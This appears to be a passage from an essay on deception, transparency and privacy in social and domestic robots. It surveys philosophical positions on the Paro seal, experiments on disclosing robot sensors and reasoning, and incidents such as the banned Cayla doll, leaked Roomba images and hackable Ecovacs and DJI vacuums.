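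*We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, a reply by the Sheffield computer scientists Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), describes Sorell and Draper's position on Paro. By this account, Sorell and Draper define deception as "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and the relevant false belief is that the robot is a real person or animal. Paro can comfort people without anyone trying to convince them that it is a real seal, so by this definition it deceives nobody. Sorell and Draper also consider deception wrong only if the deceiver is manipulating someone for selfish ends. A nurse who told a resident that Paro was alive would be deceiving her, but not wrongly if the aim was only to calm her.

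In *Vulnerable users*, Collins (2017) argued that both halves of the rule, the ban on deceptive design and the demand for transparency, fail because nobody has defined "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". Sharkey and Sharkey report that she also argued that the developers of animal-like robots do not intend to convince users that the robots are alive. Shibata's reasons for choosing a seal support her claim about developers' intentions, but a resident may still believe something the developer never intended.

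Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by what the resident comes to believe. They point to some care homes that give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, made as children's toys. Many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some will give up their own bed so that it can sleep. The toymaker did not intend this belief, but it is still false. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that if Paro's looks and movements lead someone to think it has feelings, that person has been deceived, whatever Shibata intended.

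The doll is a good argument against requiring intent, but it also shows that almost any object can deceive somebody, so a flat ban on deception would be impossible to obey. Sharkey and Sharkey avoid this problem by arguing that deception is wrong only when it does harm. They accept that Paro can improve people's health and well-being. But they worry that relatives may visit less often because the robot seems to meet an old person's need for company, or that staff may trust a robot with decisions it cannot make. They argue that makers and sellers are partly responsible for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen, and mention the toy robot Cozmo, which was marketed as having "real emotions".

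They would also reverse the burden of proof by requiring makers of robots for young children or vulnerable old people to show that a product benefits its users before it could be sold, much as drug companies must.

That is a heavy demand given how little anyone knows about the harm. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that much of what they fear is speculative, since no ethics committee would approve an experiment that left a child with only robots for company. One research programme that combined surveys, laboratory experiments and longer field studies found that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little effect on users.

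When a Paro only calms a resident, the two pairs of authors disagree mostly about what to call deception. Sorell and Draper would say there was no deception, Sharkey and Sharkey would say there was harmless deception, and neither pair would blame the maker. They disagree in substance when a well-meant robot does foreseeable damage, for example when a family stops visiting. Sharkey and Sharkey seem right about that case, since good intentions don't excuse a toymaker for a choking hazard.

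### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher pays less attention to the designer's state of mind and more to what the false belief is about. He separates three kinds of deception:

- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* occurs when a robot seems to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
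- *Hidden state deception* occurs when a robot gives a signal that conceals a capacity or inner state it does have.

Paro's apparent affection is of the superficial kind, which Danaher thinks is usually not deception. He bases this on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. People cannot see into other minds, so they judge whether a partner or a dog cares for them by how it behaves. If a robot fully and consistently behaves as if it cares, they have equally good grounds for treating its care as real. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher takes no position on what minds are made of. He also accepts that people can jump to conclusions. Painted eyes on a robot do not show that it can see, so an observer should check whether its gaze follows people or whether it can describe what they are wearing.

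Ethical behaviourism fits badly with one worry behind Principle 4, that a manufacturer could charge an owner for satisfying a toy's supposed needs. If the toy consistently behaves as though it were lonely, the theory seems to imply that the owner should take the loneliness seriously. Danaher could apply another of his tests and ask whose motives the robot's signals really serve. That would expose the manufacturer, but only by relying on facts beyond the robot's behaviour. Similarly, learning that Paro's reaction to a blow depends on the patient's diagnosis provides evidence about its feelings that stroking it could not.

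Danaher calls hidden state deception betrayal, at least when companion robots do it. He takes the idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" relations, such as a sale, from "thick" ones, such as friendship, which rest on shared history and carry duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives a person good reason to rethink a thick relation. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites a thick relation, so it should not be able to escape the duties by pointing out that the robot is a machine. Danaher adds that external state deception can occasionally be a betrayal too, as when a companion robot keeps giving bad advice.

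### A robot that records while it seems to look away

The disagreement about Paro matters much less for Kaminski and colleagues' robot with the averted eyes and the hidden camera.

If the manufacturer designed the robot this way on purpose, to collect footage it could sell, then it intentionally created a false belief for its own benefit, which is deception under Sorell and Draper's definition. They judged Paro by whether people took it for a living animal, but their definition isn't limited to that belief. Sharkey and Sharkey would count the design as deception whatever the motive. They warn that people who think a robot is their friend may confide in it without realising where the information will go, and they want the law to require that any sharing of such information be "transparent and explicit". Under Danaher's account, the design is clearly hidden state deception.

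Collins's criticism also counts little, if at all, against a rule on sensors. The 2017 amendment drops the word "vulnerable" and does not rely on "machine nature", though "mislead" would still need a definition. A manufacturer can list its robot's microphones even if it does not know what the robot's machine nature is.

If a designer carelessly puts friendly eyes on an all-round camera because they look nice, Sorell and Draper would find no deception, because the designer didn't intend to create a false belief. Danaher might agree, because his definition requires the misleading signal to serve an ulterior purpose. Of the four positions, only Sharkey and Sharkey's clearly counts this as deception, and only if harm results.

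Betrayal is also a poor basis for protecting bystanders. A plumber who comes to fix the boiler has no thick relation with the household's robot, so it cannot betray him, even though its camera records him too. Danaher would still call it deceptive for the robot to avert its eyes while recording. But outside thick relations, he is more willing to accept that a greater good justifies hidden recording, for example when a government is trying to predict a terrorist attack.

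A duty to disclose a robot's sensors can be justified without claiming that the robot deceives anyone. Food law can require a baker to list nuts because customers need the information to protect themselves. The privacy argument works the same way, and people on every side of the Paro dispute can accept it because it doesn't require them to decide whether the seal's affection is fake. Applied to Paro, it would mean telling residents, relatives and staff that the seal responds to sound as well as touch.

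### Whether openness destroys the comfort

Machine-nature transparency is more controversial, because it might reduce the comfort that makes such robots useful. Bryson replied that this is a question for experiments. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, gave a reason to expect the comfort to survive. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple geometric shapes moving, and viewers saw characters with motives. They could be moved by the story while knowing that they were watching shapes. Prescott thinks people may likewise see robots as more than tools, however transparent their machine nature is, and that a real emotional response to a robot does not require a false belief. He disclosed that he was a director of a company developing companion robots, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

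If he is right, openness costs little, but it also does less to prevent overcharging than the authors of Principle 4 hoped.

Shibata's own figures offer some support. Roughly 700 Paros had been sold in Japan by 2007. Of the 72 owners who answered a survey, about 80 per cent were private individuals, and almost all the owners were animal lovers who could not keep a pet. People who buy Paro for that reason presumably know it is a robot. The survey did not cover the harder case of a patient who never chose Paro and may not understand what it is.

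Clinical results do not settle that case. AIST reports that in a randomised trial with 60 patients in the United States, Paro improved patients' mental state and reduced their use of medicines by 30 per cent. But evidence that Paro helps does not show that a false belief about it helps. To test this, staff would have to explain to some patients, and not to others, that the seal is a machine.

*Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 144 children aged eight and nine interacted with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Children who were told that the robot lacked human psychological capacities saw it as less human-like and trusted it less than the control group did, but they felt no less close to it. Van Straten concluded from her doctoral research that children may see a robot as a potential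 friend whatever they know about its limits (University of Amsterdam, 2021). It may therefore be possible to get the benefits without "deceiving" children.

Another experiment, with 276 children aged eight to ten, had less encouraging results. This time the robot itself explained that it was a machine without human psychological capacities, and the children who heard this trusted it less and felt less close to it. The explanation had this effect by making the robot seem less human-like to them, as the roboticists who defend deception would predict. The smaller experiment may have had too few children to detect such a drop, or the message may affect children more when it comes from the robot.

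Researchers often control a robot secretly while a child talks to it, an arrangement known as a "Wizard of Oz" set-up. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne tested how revealing the operator affects children's views of the robot. In their experiment, 168 children aged seven to ten met a Nao robot once. The remote control was open for some children and hidden from others, and in each group the robot described itself to only some of the children. Children who knew about the operator thought the robot less autonomous and less human-like. Neither the open control nor the self-description changed how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it.

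Disclosure weakens the bond only in some cases, and Bryson's guess that engagement can survive without deception looks right for many children. The drop in trust may not be a loss, because a child who trusts a robot a little less may also tell it fewer secrets, though these experiments did not test that.

Applying these results to Paro's patients would be rash. The children met a talking plastic humanoid and could understand the explanation, while a person with dementia may hold a warm, furry seal every day for years and forget the explanation within hours. The philosopher Matthias Scheutz suggested a law requiring robots to remind users continuously that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment and think it might take away the relief from anxiety that makes a robot pet useful in therapy. For a patient with dementia, it seems kinder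 to give the explanation to the family and staff, who can watch for harm, and to answer honestly if the patient asks.

None of this gives a manufacturer a reason not to disclose a microphone. The children in these experiments learned about the robot's mind or its operator, and facts of that kind might make a robot less enjoyable. Relatives and care staff can know exactly what a robot picks up without reducing the patient's enjoyment of it.

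## Experiments on robots that show their sensors or their reasoning

Disclosing a robot's sensors helps people protect themselves only if they misjudge what the robot can sense, an indicator corrects the mistake, and they then act differently, such as by stepping out of a camera's view. An indicator is a light, sound or movement that shows a sensor is active, though some researchers also use the word for markings that show where a camera can see.

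The evidence is patchy, partly because the subject is young. In *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues (2018) wrote that research on human-robot interaction had "barely begun to think about privacy", and they could list only a few studies. Some of the most useful experiments used laptops instead of robots.

Many researchers also asked people what they would like without observing what they did, which can differ from what they say. For *Users protect their privacy if they can* (2018), interviewers approached 113 people using laptops in places such as libraries, cafés and trains, asked about their attitudes and noted whether each person had covered the webcam. People's opinion of webcam covers helped to explain whether they used one, but their general attitude to privacy had no clear effect.

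### Where people think the sensors are

*Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews about a social robot, published by Lee and colleagues in 2011. The interviewees underestimated the robot because it had a human shape. They believed that its camera worked like human eyes and could not see behind it, which is the mistake that worried Schafer and Edwards. They also said they did not mind the robot recording them as long as they knew about it, but they worried that it might record by accident while moving around.

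Interviews like these show that some people hold the belief, but not how many. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* measures this. The researchers recruited 41 people at their university, with an average age of 21, and sat them opposite Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Pepper's camera covers 54.4 degrees from side to side, while a human sees more than 180. Participants had to finish a model aeroplane using parts and tools from the robot's table. They asked Pepper to hand over the items they thought it could see, and said they would fetch the others themselves.

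With nothing to guide them, participants were right 66 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, and the team could not firmly rule it out statistically. About half the participants said they had experience with robots, so ordinary householders might do worse. The result fits the claim that people misjudge robot cameras, but it comes from one robot and a task in which nobody had anything to hide.

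There is less evidence that a human-like appearance changes how people feel about their privacy. Jayaraman, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy and utility perceptions of social robots in healthcare*, showed 239 people animations set in a hospital waiting room, a patient's room and a home. Each person saw one of three robots, ranging from the machine-like Moro to Geminoid, which closely resembles a human. The setting and the robot's task affected people's views on privacy more than its appearance did. This doesn't refute Schafer and Edwards, because the researchers asked about trust and concern, not about where people thought the sensors were. Someone who wrongly believes an android sees only through its eyes has no reason to report extra concern.

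### Showing a robot's field of view

The team that worked with Pepper also tested four ways of marking what the robot could see. Participants wore a headset that added virtual shapes to their view of the real robot and table. Each person saw the robot without any marking, then with each of the two markings around the eyes, in varying order, and finally with one of the two markings that reached the table.

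| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No marking | 66% |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% |
| Panels running from the eyes to the table | 81% |
| Blocks standing on the table | 95% |

The blocks on the table worked best because they showed which objects were out of view, but they require a headset or perhaps an overhead projector. The eye sockets are more interesting for a manufacturer because they could be moulded in plastic and seen by anybody in the room without equipment. The designers moved the virtual eyeball back until lines from its centre past the edges of the socket formed an angle of 54.4 degrees, the same as the camera's.

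These percentages rest on very few answers, since each person judged only one object with each marking. The researchers also compared each score with chance rather than with the score for the unmarked robot, so the rise from 66 to 71 per cent may not be a real effect. They accept that the blocks beside the eyes did not help.

The panels failed in a more worrying way. They were meant to hide the areas that Pepper could not see, but the four people who judged wrongly took them for beams of vision and concluded that the robot saw only what lay inside them. These four rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average. If people misread a marking on a household robot in this way, somebody might undress in full view of the camera, convinced that it pointed elsewhere. Makers should therefore test a marking on strangers before selling the robot, because people who misread it may not realise that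 they need help.

Eye sockets would also be of little use on the robot in Schafer and Edwards's main example, which senses heat in every direction. A socket can show that a camera sees less than a human eye, but it cannot show that a sensor detects more. That robot would need words, a symbol or a different kind of body to show what it can sense.

### A live display of the robot's decisions

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), at the University of Bath, argue for a broader kind of transparency in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*. They say people should be able to ask a robot for an accurate account of its abilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, and of anything unexpected. Their software, ABOD3, displays part of this account on a screen while the robot is running.

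The group's test robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches a space for people. Its program contains six "drives", or possible goals, each with a priority and a condition that activates it. Most of the time R5 roams. If its infrared sensors detect an obstacle close by, the Emergency Avoid drive takes over, and the robot backs up a little and turns towards the clearer side. If R5 is near an obstacle and detects heat that might come from a person, the Detect Human drive makes it move about and flash coloured lights. The lights encourage the person to move, and movement detected by the heat sensor confirms that somebody is there. The other drives make R5 scan ahead while it moves, call for help if its motors are under strain, and shut down temporarily to save the battery.

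R5 continually reports over wifi which parts of this plan are active. ABOD3 draws the plan as a branching diagram whose parts flash when the program calls them, glow more strongly with repeated use and fade when idle. A viewer can see Emergency Avoid light up as the robot backs away from a wall. Users can hide the detailed branches, and in the tests the researchers showed mainly the six drives.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether this helped people who had no training with the robot. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included the ABOD3 display. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which video each person had seen marked the answers out of six. The average score was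 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it.

The second experiment took place at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the real robot. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. As in the first experiment, people who saw the display understood the robot much better. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. However, the online viewers who saw the display earned only a little over half the marks, and they had watched closely because they had been asked to.

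Online participants who saw no display did not seem to realise how little they had understood. When asked whether they understood the robot's objective, 68 per cent said yes, compared with 74 per cent of those who saw the display. People this confident are unlikely to look up a robot in the register that Boden and colleagues suggested.

The display had a side effect that is in some tension with Principle 4. In the online experiment, 65 per cent of those who saw it said the robot was "thinking", against 36 per cent of those who did not, though they did not rate the robot as more intelligent. "Thinking" may be a fair word for a machine that chooses between goals, and labels such as "Sleep" probably encouraged people to use it. But a maker who wants people to remember that a robot is a machine should not assume that showing them its decisions will be enough.

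R5 finds people by their body heat, one of the abilities that Schafer and Edwards thought people would not suspect. The questionnaire had no question about whether participants had realised this. The Bath experiments show that a live display can correct mistakes about what a robot is doing, but it is only a reasonable guess that a similar display would correct mistakes about what the robot senses.

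A screen isn't always practical, so Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot speak its decisions aloud. In their initial experiments, people understood the robot significantly better when it spoke, by about as much as with the visual display. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) moved the display to the user's phone, which would suit a robot without a screen. Speech, though, has the advantage that bystanders don't need to take out a phone.

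### Too much information

Theodorou and colleagues warn that a robot that shows everything to everyone may become unusable. A program like R5's can call parts of its plan thousands of times a minute. An engineer tracing a fault may need that detail, but someone receiving a parcel from a robot does not. Theodorou and colleagues suggest adjusting the level of detail to the user, the type of robot and its purpose. For example, a layperson might see a swarm of small robots as one machine with average values, or a progress bar might replace a list of actions.

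They had also expected that so much information would be hard to convey by sound alone. The muttering robot suggests that sound can work if the designer chooses what to announce.

They also warn about sensors, citing a field study by Tullio and colleagues in which people without a technical background could grasp basic ideas about machine learning but neither understood nor remembered information from technical inputs such as sensors. Listing a robot's components would therefore be a poor way to make its sensors transparent. Few people will know what "passive infrared" means, but most can understand "this robot can detect your body heat in the dark".

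Displaying what a robot is sensing can also create a new privacy risk, because its maker has to make the data retrievable, and hackers, companies or governments may then try to retrieve it too. A live camera feed carries this risk, but a notice about what the sensors can detect avoids it because it contains no recordings.

Theodorou and colleagues did not test how much information is too much. Their advice is plausible, and the misread panels on Pepper's table support part of it, since even a simple picture of one camera's view confused some people. But the advice gives makers no number or rule, and they can find the right amount for a particular product only by testing it on the people who will live or work near it.

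### Noticing the light

The researchers in the Pepper and R5 experiments asked participants to pay attention to the robot, but a small recording light has to catch the attention of people who are busy with something else. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested how well the light beside a laptop's webcam does this in *Somebody's Watching Me?*.

The researchers told 98 people that the study was about how people perform computer tasks. Each person spent at least ten minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video. At a random moment, the laptop's webcam recorded for ten seconds with its blue light on. It did this again later, while participants filled in a paper test in front of the laptop. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened, then gave them a list of events to choose from.

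After the computer task, only 28 per cent of participants mentioned the light or the camera unprompted, and 45 per cent chose the light from the list. For the paper task, the figures were zero and 5 per cent. The recordings supported these answers. Among participants with usable videos, 49 per cent had looked at the camera during the computer task and 4 per cent during the paper task. Of the 44 people who said they had noticed a light while using the computer, 20 did not say that the camera had recorded them, so some may not have known what the light meant.

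When the researchers added large symbols on the screen, 93 per cent noticed during computer tasks and 59 per cent during other tasks, a large improvement. The small light therefore failed at least partly because of its design, although many people still missed the symbols when they were not using the computer.

People near a home robot are more like the participants doing the paper test than those looking at a screen. They may be cooking or asleep, or the robot may be facing away from them. Outdoors, people may miss the robot itself as well as its light. In a street study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), for much of the time most passers-by walked past without noticing the robot.

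A light is also useless to people who can't see it. Visually impaired people interviewed for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) wanted to know what robots were capturing and why. One found it especially distressing that "somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them". A spoken notice or a distinct sound would reach them, as well as a sighted person in the next room. But a robot that announces every recording would soon become irritating, so sound may work better when a sensor switches on than throughout the time it is active.

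### What people say they would prefer

Windl and colleagues have made the largest attempt to find better signals for home robots. They first asked 90 people online to rate their concern about twelve imagined assistants. Concern was higher for assistants that could move and handle objects more freely. One participant complained that a robot that could move between floors would leave "no safe place in the house".

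Interviewees in *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of privacy concerns about social robots at home, did not generally see movement as a main worry. A few thought it would make other risks worse. One imagined a robot digging through her purse to look at her credit cards. The two results may differ because Windl and colleagues varied movement between descriptions, which would have drawn attention to it.

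The researchers then ran three focus groups with 22 people, who sketched ways for a robot to show the state of its camera, microphone and internet connection. The groups came up with 86 signals. In 33 of them, which the researchers called interventions, the robot physically prevents itself from sensing or connecting, for example by covering its camera. The other 53 only inform people, through lights, words, gestures or posture.

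In the final survey, 1,720 people each read a one-sentence description of one signal and rated it on eight scales. Most signals scored about equally well. The three that people thought protected their privacy best were a physical cover over the camera, a detachable microphone that the robot removes, and a microphone cable that it unplugs. Eight of the ten best signals overall were interventions. A robot that destroys itself scored well for privacy and trust, but people found it by far the most disturbing.

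The robot scored lowest for privacy when it faced the wall, covered its ears with its hands or parked against a pillow. The low score for covered ears is reassuring because it shows that people were suspicious of the gesture, at least on paper. A robot's microphones may be nowhere near its ears, so covering them could give a false sense of safety.

Although the survey had a large sample, it measures only whether people like a signal once they know what it means, and cannot show whether they would notice or understand it. Participants read what each signal meant, for instance that the robot was crossing its arms to show that it had disconnected from the internet. Crossed arms scored among the best, but few visitors would guess that meaning if nobody told them. Only about 20 people rated each signal, and their ratings varied widely, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight.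 Windl and colleagues warn that answers about imagined robots may not match behaviour, and recommend testing prototypes.

Nearly all these signals also show that a sensor is *off*. That helps an owner who wants a private conversation, but Schafer and Edwards wanted people to know what a robot can sense when it is on.

The preference for physical barriers still makes sense. As one focus group member pointed out, trusting a light means trusting the company that controls it. Portnoff and colleagues mention an attack on older Mac laptops that recorded video without turning on the light. A cover over the lens works even if the software misreports whether the camera is on, provided there isn't a second camera.

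*Ask Before It Tells* (2026) describes a bedside robot built on this idea. Its camera lens is the pupil of its eye, and when somebody shows it a palm, the robot is supposed to turn its head to the wall and draw the lens back behind an "eyelid". People would be right to read this eye as a camera, unlike the false eyes that Schafer and Edwards criticised. But the trials did not include the privacy gesture, and the designers say nobody has yet tested whether people understand it.

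Another option is to fit a less revealing sensor. In a survey for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), 77 per cent of participants thought ordinary colour images could violate their privacy. Participants were more likely to see depth images, which record distances, as protecting it. For basic privacy, many accepted colour images of no more than 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to read a letter on a table. The survey recorded only opinions about pictures, but a camera that captures so little detail would protect people whether or not they noticed it.

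Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues (2018), in *Be more transparent and users will like you*, considered robots that collect personal information in public places, where the law in major jurisdictions requires organisations to explain the collection and obtain consent. *Privacy by design in machine learning data collection* had earlier proposed an experiment of this kind to measure how transparency and a robot's physical body affect privacy concerns and user experience. A finding that people like transparent robots would give shops a commercial reason to be transparent, but it would not show that the explanations help people protect themselves. A friendly explanation could even persuade them to share more information.

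### What people do near a camera or a robot

Caine and colleagues observed how 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community behaved in a five-room research house at Indiana University. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups of six. One group had a camera on the wall, another had a low wheeled robot that stayed still with a webcam on top, and the third had the same robot following them around while a research assistant controlled it remotely.

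The researchers asked each participant to name a possible caregiver and imagine that this person was monitoring them through the device. They then gave participants a harmless secret by asking them to prepare a surprise birthday party for the caregiver. Participants phoned a guest, blew up a balloon, hung a banner, accepted a flower delivery and put on a "happy birthday" T-shirt, while the researchers recorded whether they tried to hide any of it.

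Some participants covered the camera, turned the robot's webcam away, prepared the party in another room, spoke vaguely on the phone or walked backwards to hide what they were carrying. The researchers had expected the moving robot to prompt the most precautions, because it made the monitoring obvious. Instead, four of the six people with the wall camera took precautions, compared with one of the six with each robot.

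The groups were so small that a few different participants could have changed the result. After combining the two robot groups, Caine and colleagues calculated a p-value of .057, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the type of device had no effect. They call this significant, although it is just above the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

In interviews, participants seemed to understand the robots. They compared the stationary robot to Skype or a remote television, and those with the moving robot knew that it was following them. Some people said they did not hide because it had never occurred to them or because they were busy following instructions. One said of the moving robot, "I paid no attention to it." Others assumed that the caregiver was already on the way over and not watching.

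Another participant thought the robot was in the wrong place to see, and may have been right, since its body was only about 15 centimetres high, while the wall camera looked down from near the ceiling. Rueben and colleagues recommend mounting cameras low so that a robot can't see papers on desks and tables. Some of the people who took no precautions near the robot may have been right about what its camera could see.

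The participants' answers about daily life show a similar pattern. People who had been with the wall camera or the stationary robot said they would be much less comfortable having sex with a partner in a home with that device. Those who had been with the moving robot reported hardly any change. Caine and colleagues suggest that these participants may have thought they could send the robot out of the room. If so, a robot that reliably leaves when asked might do more for privacy than one with a better light. This evidence is again self-reported.

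The experiment shows that a visible webcam, or even a robot following them closely, does not always prompt people to take precautions. Nobody received an indicator, so the experiment doesn't show what one would add. Even people who notice a recording light may carry on as before because they are resigned to data collection. Some interviewees in *Is it always watching?* were uncomfortable about a robot collecting their data but saw it as inevitable.

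None of these experiments gave some people accurate information about a robot's sensors, withheld it from others, and then compared how they protected themselves. The surprise party would suit that test well. Researchers could use the same robot for everybody, show half the participants when it was recording and how far it could see, and count how many people in each group hid the balloon.

Even if the two halves behaved alike, there would be a case for disclosure, because only people who have the information can choose not to hide. But manufacturers have no good evidence yet that a light on a robot protects anyone. A covered lens, a coarser image or a camera too low to see the table is safer, where the robot can still do its work, because it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a light.

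## A listening doll and robot vacuum cleaners with cameras

In the experiments on indicators, the laptops and robots worked as the researchers had set them up to. In a home, however, a stranger can take control of a product, or the product can send recordings to people its owner has never heard of. Both problems have come up with toys and robot vacuum cleaners, and a light or a label would have helped in only some of the cases.

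### A doll that Germany banned

My Friend Cayla, a doll from the American company Genesis Toys, could chat with children and answer their questions. It did this using a microphone and a Bluetooth app that exchanged data over the internet with an outside voice-recognition company (Snopes, 2017). On 17 February 2017 Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced that it had banned Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. Distributors had already helped the regulator take the first toys of this type off the market.

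The regulator mainly worried that such a toy could record and transmit anything a child said, or other people's conversations, without the parents' knowledge. If the manufacturer had not secured the wireless connection, anyone nearby could listen in. A company could also use the toy to advertise to the child or the parents, which is similar to the exploitation Boden and colleagues feared when owners grow fond of a robot.

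The ban was based on section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act, which covers objects whose form makes them pass for something else or which are disguised as everyday articles. The disguise or the way the object works must also make it particularly suitable for listening to another person's private speech, or taking their picture, without their noticing. Cayla looked like any other doll, but it could transmit what it heard.

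Principle 4 as written would probably not have covered this case, because Cayla was plainly a doll. The German test is much closer to Schafer and Edwards's amendment. The test depends on what the object looks like and can do, so a manufacturer can break the rule without meaning to spy on anyone. It also protects "another person", which includes a visiting friend, whereas the amendment mentions only users.

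But the two rules would lead to different products. Under the amendment, Genesis Toys could have kept selling Cayla with a visible microphone and a clear sign that it was listening. The German ban is blunter, but it protects a visitor who wouldn't have noticed the sign. In other ways the ban is narrower than the amendment. It covers sound and pictures but not body heat, and it probably doesn't apply to a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, because the robot isn't disguised as something else.

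Cayla also shows a gap in the amendment, which covers what a robot senses but not who receives that information. A parent who hears a doll answer questions can work out that it has a microphone, but was much less likely to realise that Cayla sent speech to an outside company, or that a stranger nearby might be able to listen. A notice reading "this doll can hear you" would have left out much of what the regulator objected to.

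Snopes described the ban as covering ownership as well as sale. According to Reuters' *Germany bans talking doll Cayla, citing security risk* (2017), the agency recommended that parents destroy the doll. But it planned no proceedings against parents and did not ask distributors to identify buyers. It assumed that parents would deal with the risk themselves, so some of the dolls probably stayed in use.

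### Photographs from test Roombas

In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that pictures from inside people's homes had reached social media. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba J series, a robot vacuum cleaner with a front-facing camera, had taken them. The magazine's follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), explains how they got there. iRobot shared images with contractors such as Scale AI, which hire people to label objects in pictures so that software can learn to recognise them. Workers in Venezuela then shared at least 15 images in online groups. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child's face.

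Eileen Guo, who investigated the story, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from those in Venezuela, and were not trying to violate anybody's privacy.

iRobot told Marketplace that each of these robots had a clearly visible sticker reading "video recording in progress", and that the people who used them were employees and paid data collectors who had gone through a consent process. It also said that retail Roombas lack the modifications for collecting data, and that the retail J series immediately deletes any image in which it detects a person. The company ended its contract with Scale AI soon after the magazine asked about the pictures.

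The sticker seems to have worked as a disclosure of the camera. A tester called Igor, who works in IT for a bank, mentioned it when he said that iRobot had disclosed its data collection responsibly. Nearly a dozen participants still came forward with complaints, mostly about what happened to the recordings. Greg, an engineer who had tested more than 50 products, had expected some human review, but much less than there was. Another tester had assumed that staff would look at the video only if something went wrong. Even Igor objected that the controls were so loose that a contractor could export the images.

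Participants had signed a test agreement of about 1,300 words that allowed iRobot to use their images for "machine learning and object detection". None of the agreements that testers shared with the magazine explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the pictures. iRobot replied that tests involving labelling had their own terms. Some participants admitted skimming the agreement, but they would not have learned much more by reading it carefully.

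Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a group that campaigns against surveillance, pointed out that one tester had to consent on behalf of everybody in the home. iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of any space where the robot was working, which would be hard for a family to do for several weeks. The child whose face appeared in the picture had apparently noticed the robot. Guo said he was perhaps eight or nine and had an expression of "absolute curiosity".

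### Ecovacs and a warning that an intruder could delete

iRobot chose to send its images to contractors. The Chinese company Ecovacs had a different problem, because strangers could get into its robots. In August 2024 Security Affairs reported findings by the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke that somebody nearby could take control of several models and then use their cameras and microphones. According to a TechCrunch report reposted in bdtechtube's *Ecovacs home robots can be hacked to spy on their owners* (2025), the researchers found no light on the robots to warn people that these sensors were on.

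Some models were supposed to play a recorded warning every five minutes while the camera was on, but an intruder could easily delete the sound file. Even if the file was intact, a visitor who entered the room just after the warning played could be on camera for almost five minutes before the next one.

PC Gamer reported that Ecovacs at first told users not to "worry excessively". Journalists at Australia's ABC News then accessed the camera and microphone of an Ecovacs X2 Omni with a smartphone and some help from Giese.

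In May 2024, strangers took over robots in several American homes. heise's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* describes a vacuum cleaner in Los Angeles that chased a dog while hate speech came from its speaker. In El Paso, an intruder used a robot to direct racist slurs at its owner late at night until the owner cut the power. The noise gave these intruders away, but someone who only wanted to watch would have kept quiet, and without an indicator light the household would have had little chance of noticing.

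According to Android Authority, the nearby-takeover flaw probably did not cause these incidents. Ecovacs emailed customers to get them to change their passwords. It also said it had fixed a weakness in the PIN system that protects the video feed, though Giese thought the fix was insufficient. In November 2024 the company published patches for the takeover flaw and thanked the researchers in its *Security Advisory* (2024).

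The deletable warning sound received less attention than the other flaws. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed fixes for the takeover flaw and the video PIN, but none for the sound file. According to the official US record of the sound file flaw, NVD's *CVE-2024-52328 Detail*, users "may not be aware that the camera is on" as a result. *CVE-2024-52328* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw at 2.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale. The PIN flaw scored 6.5.

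The low score makes sense to a security engineer, because an intruder who can delete the warning already has access to the robot's files and gains little by deleting it. But the people in the room need the warning most when every other protection has failed. Engineers who rank repairs by these scores will tend to fix broken indicators last.

### DJI, Shark and an American ban

Similar failures have continued on a larger scale. In February 2026, a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He found that he could access the cameras, microphones and floor plans of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

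DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January. A spokesperson told The Verge that it was fixed, but Azdoufal then showed that thousands of the robots were still sending live data, including the journalist's own review unit. DroneXL (2026) reported that the first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. It also reported in mid-February that owners could still view their own robot's camera stream without the security code.

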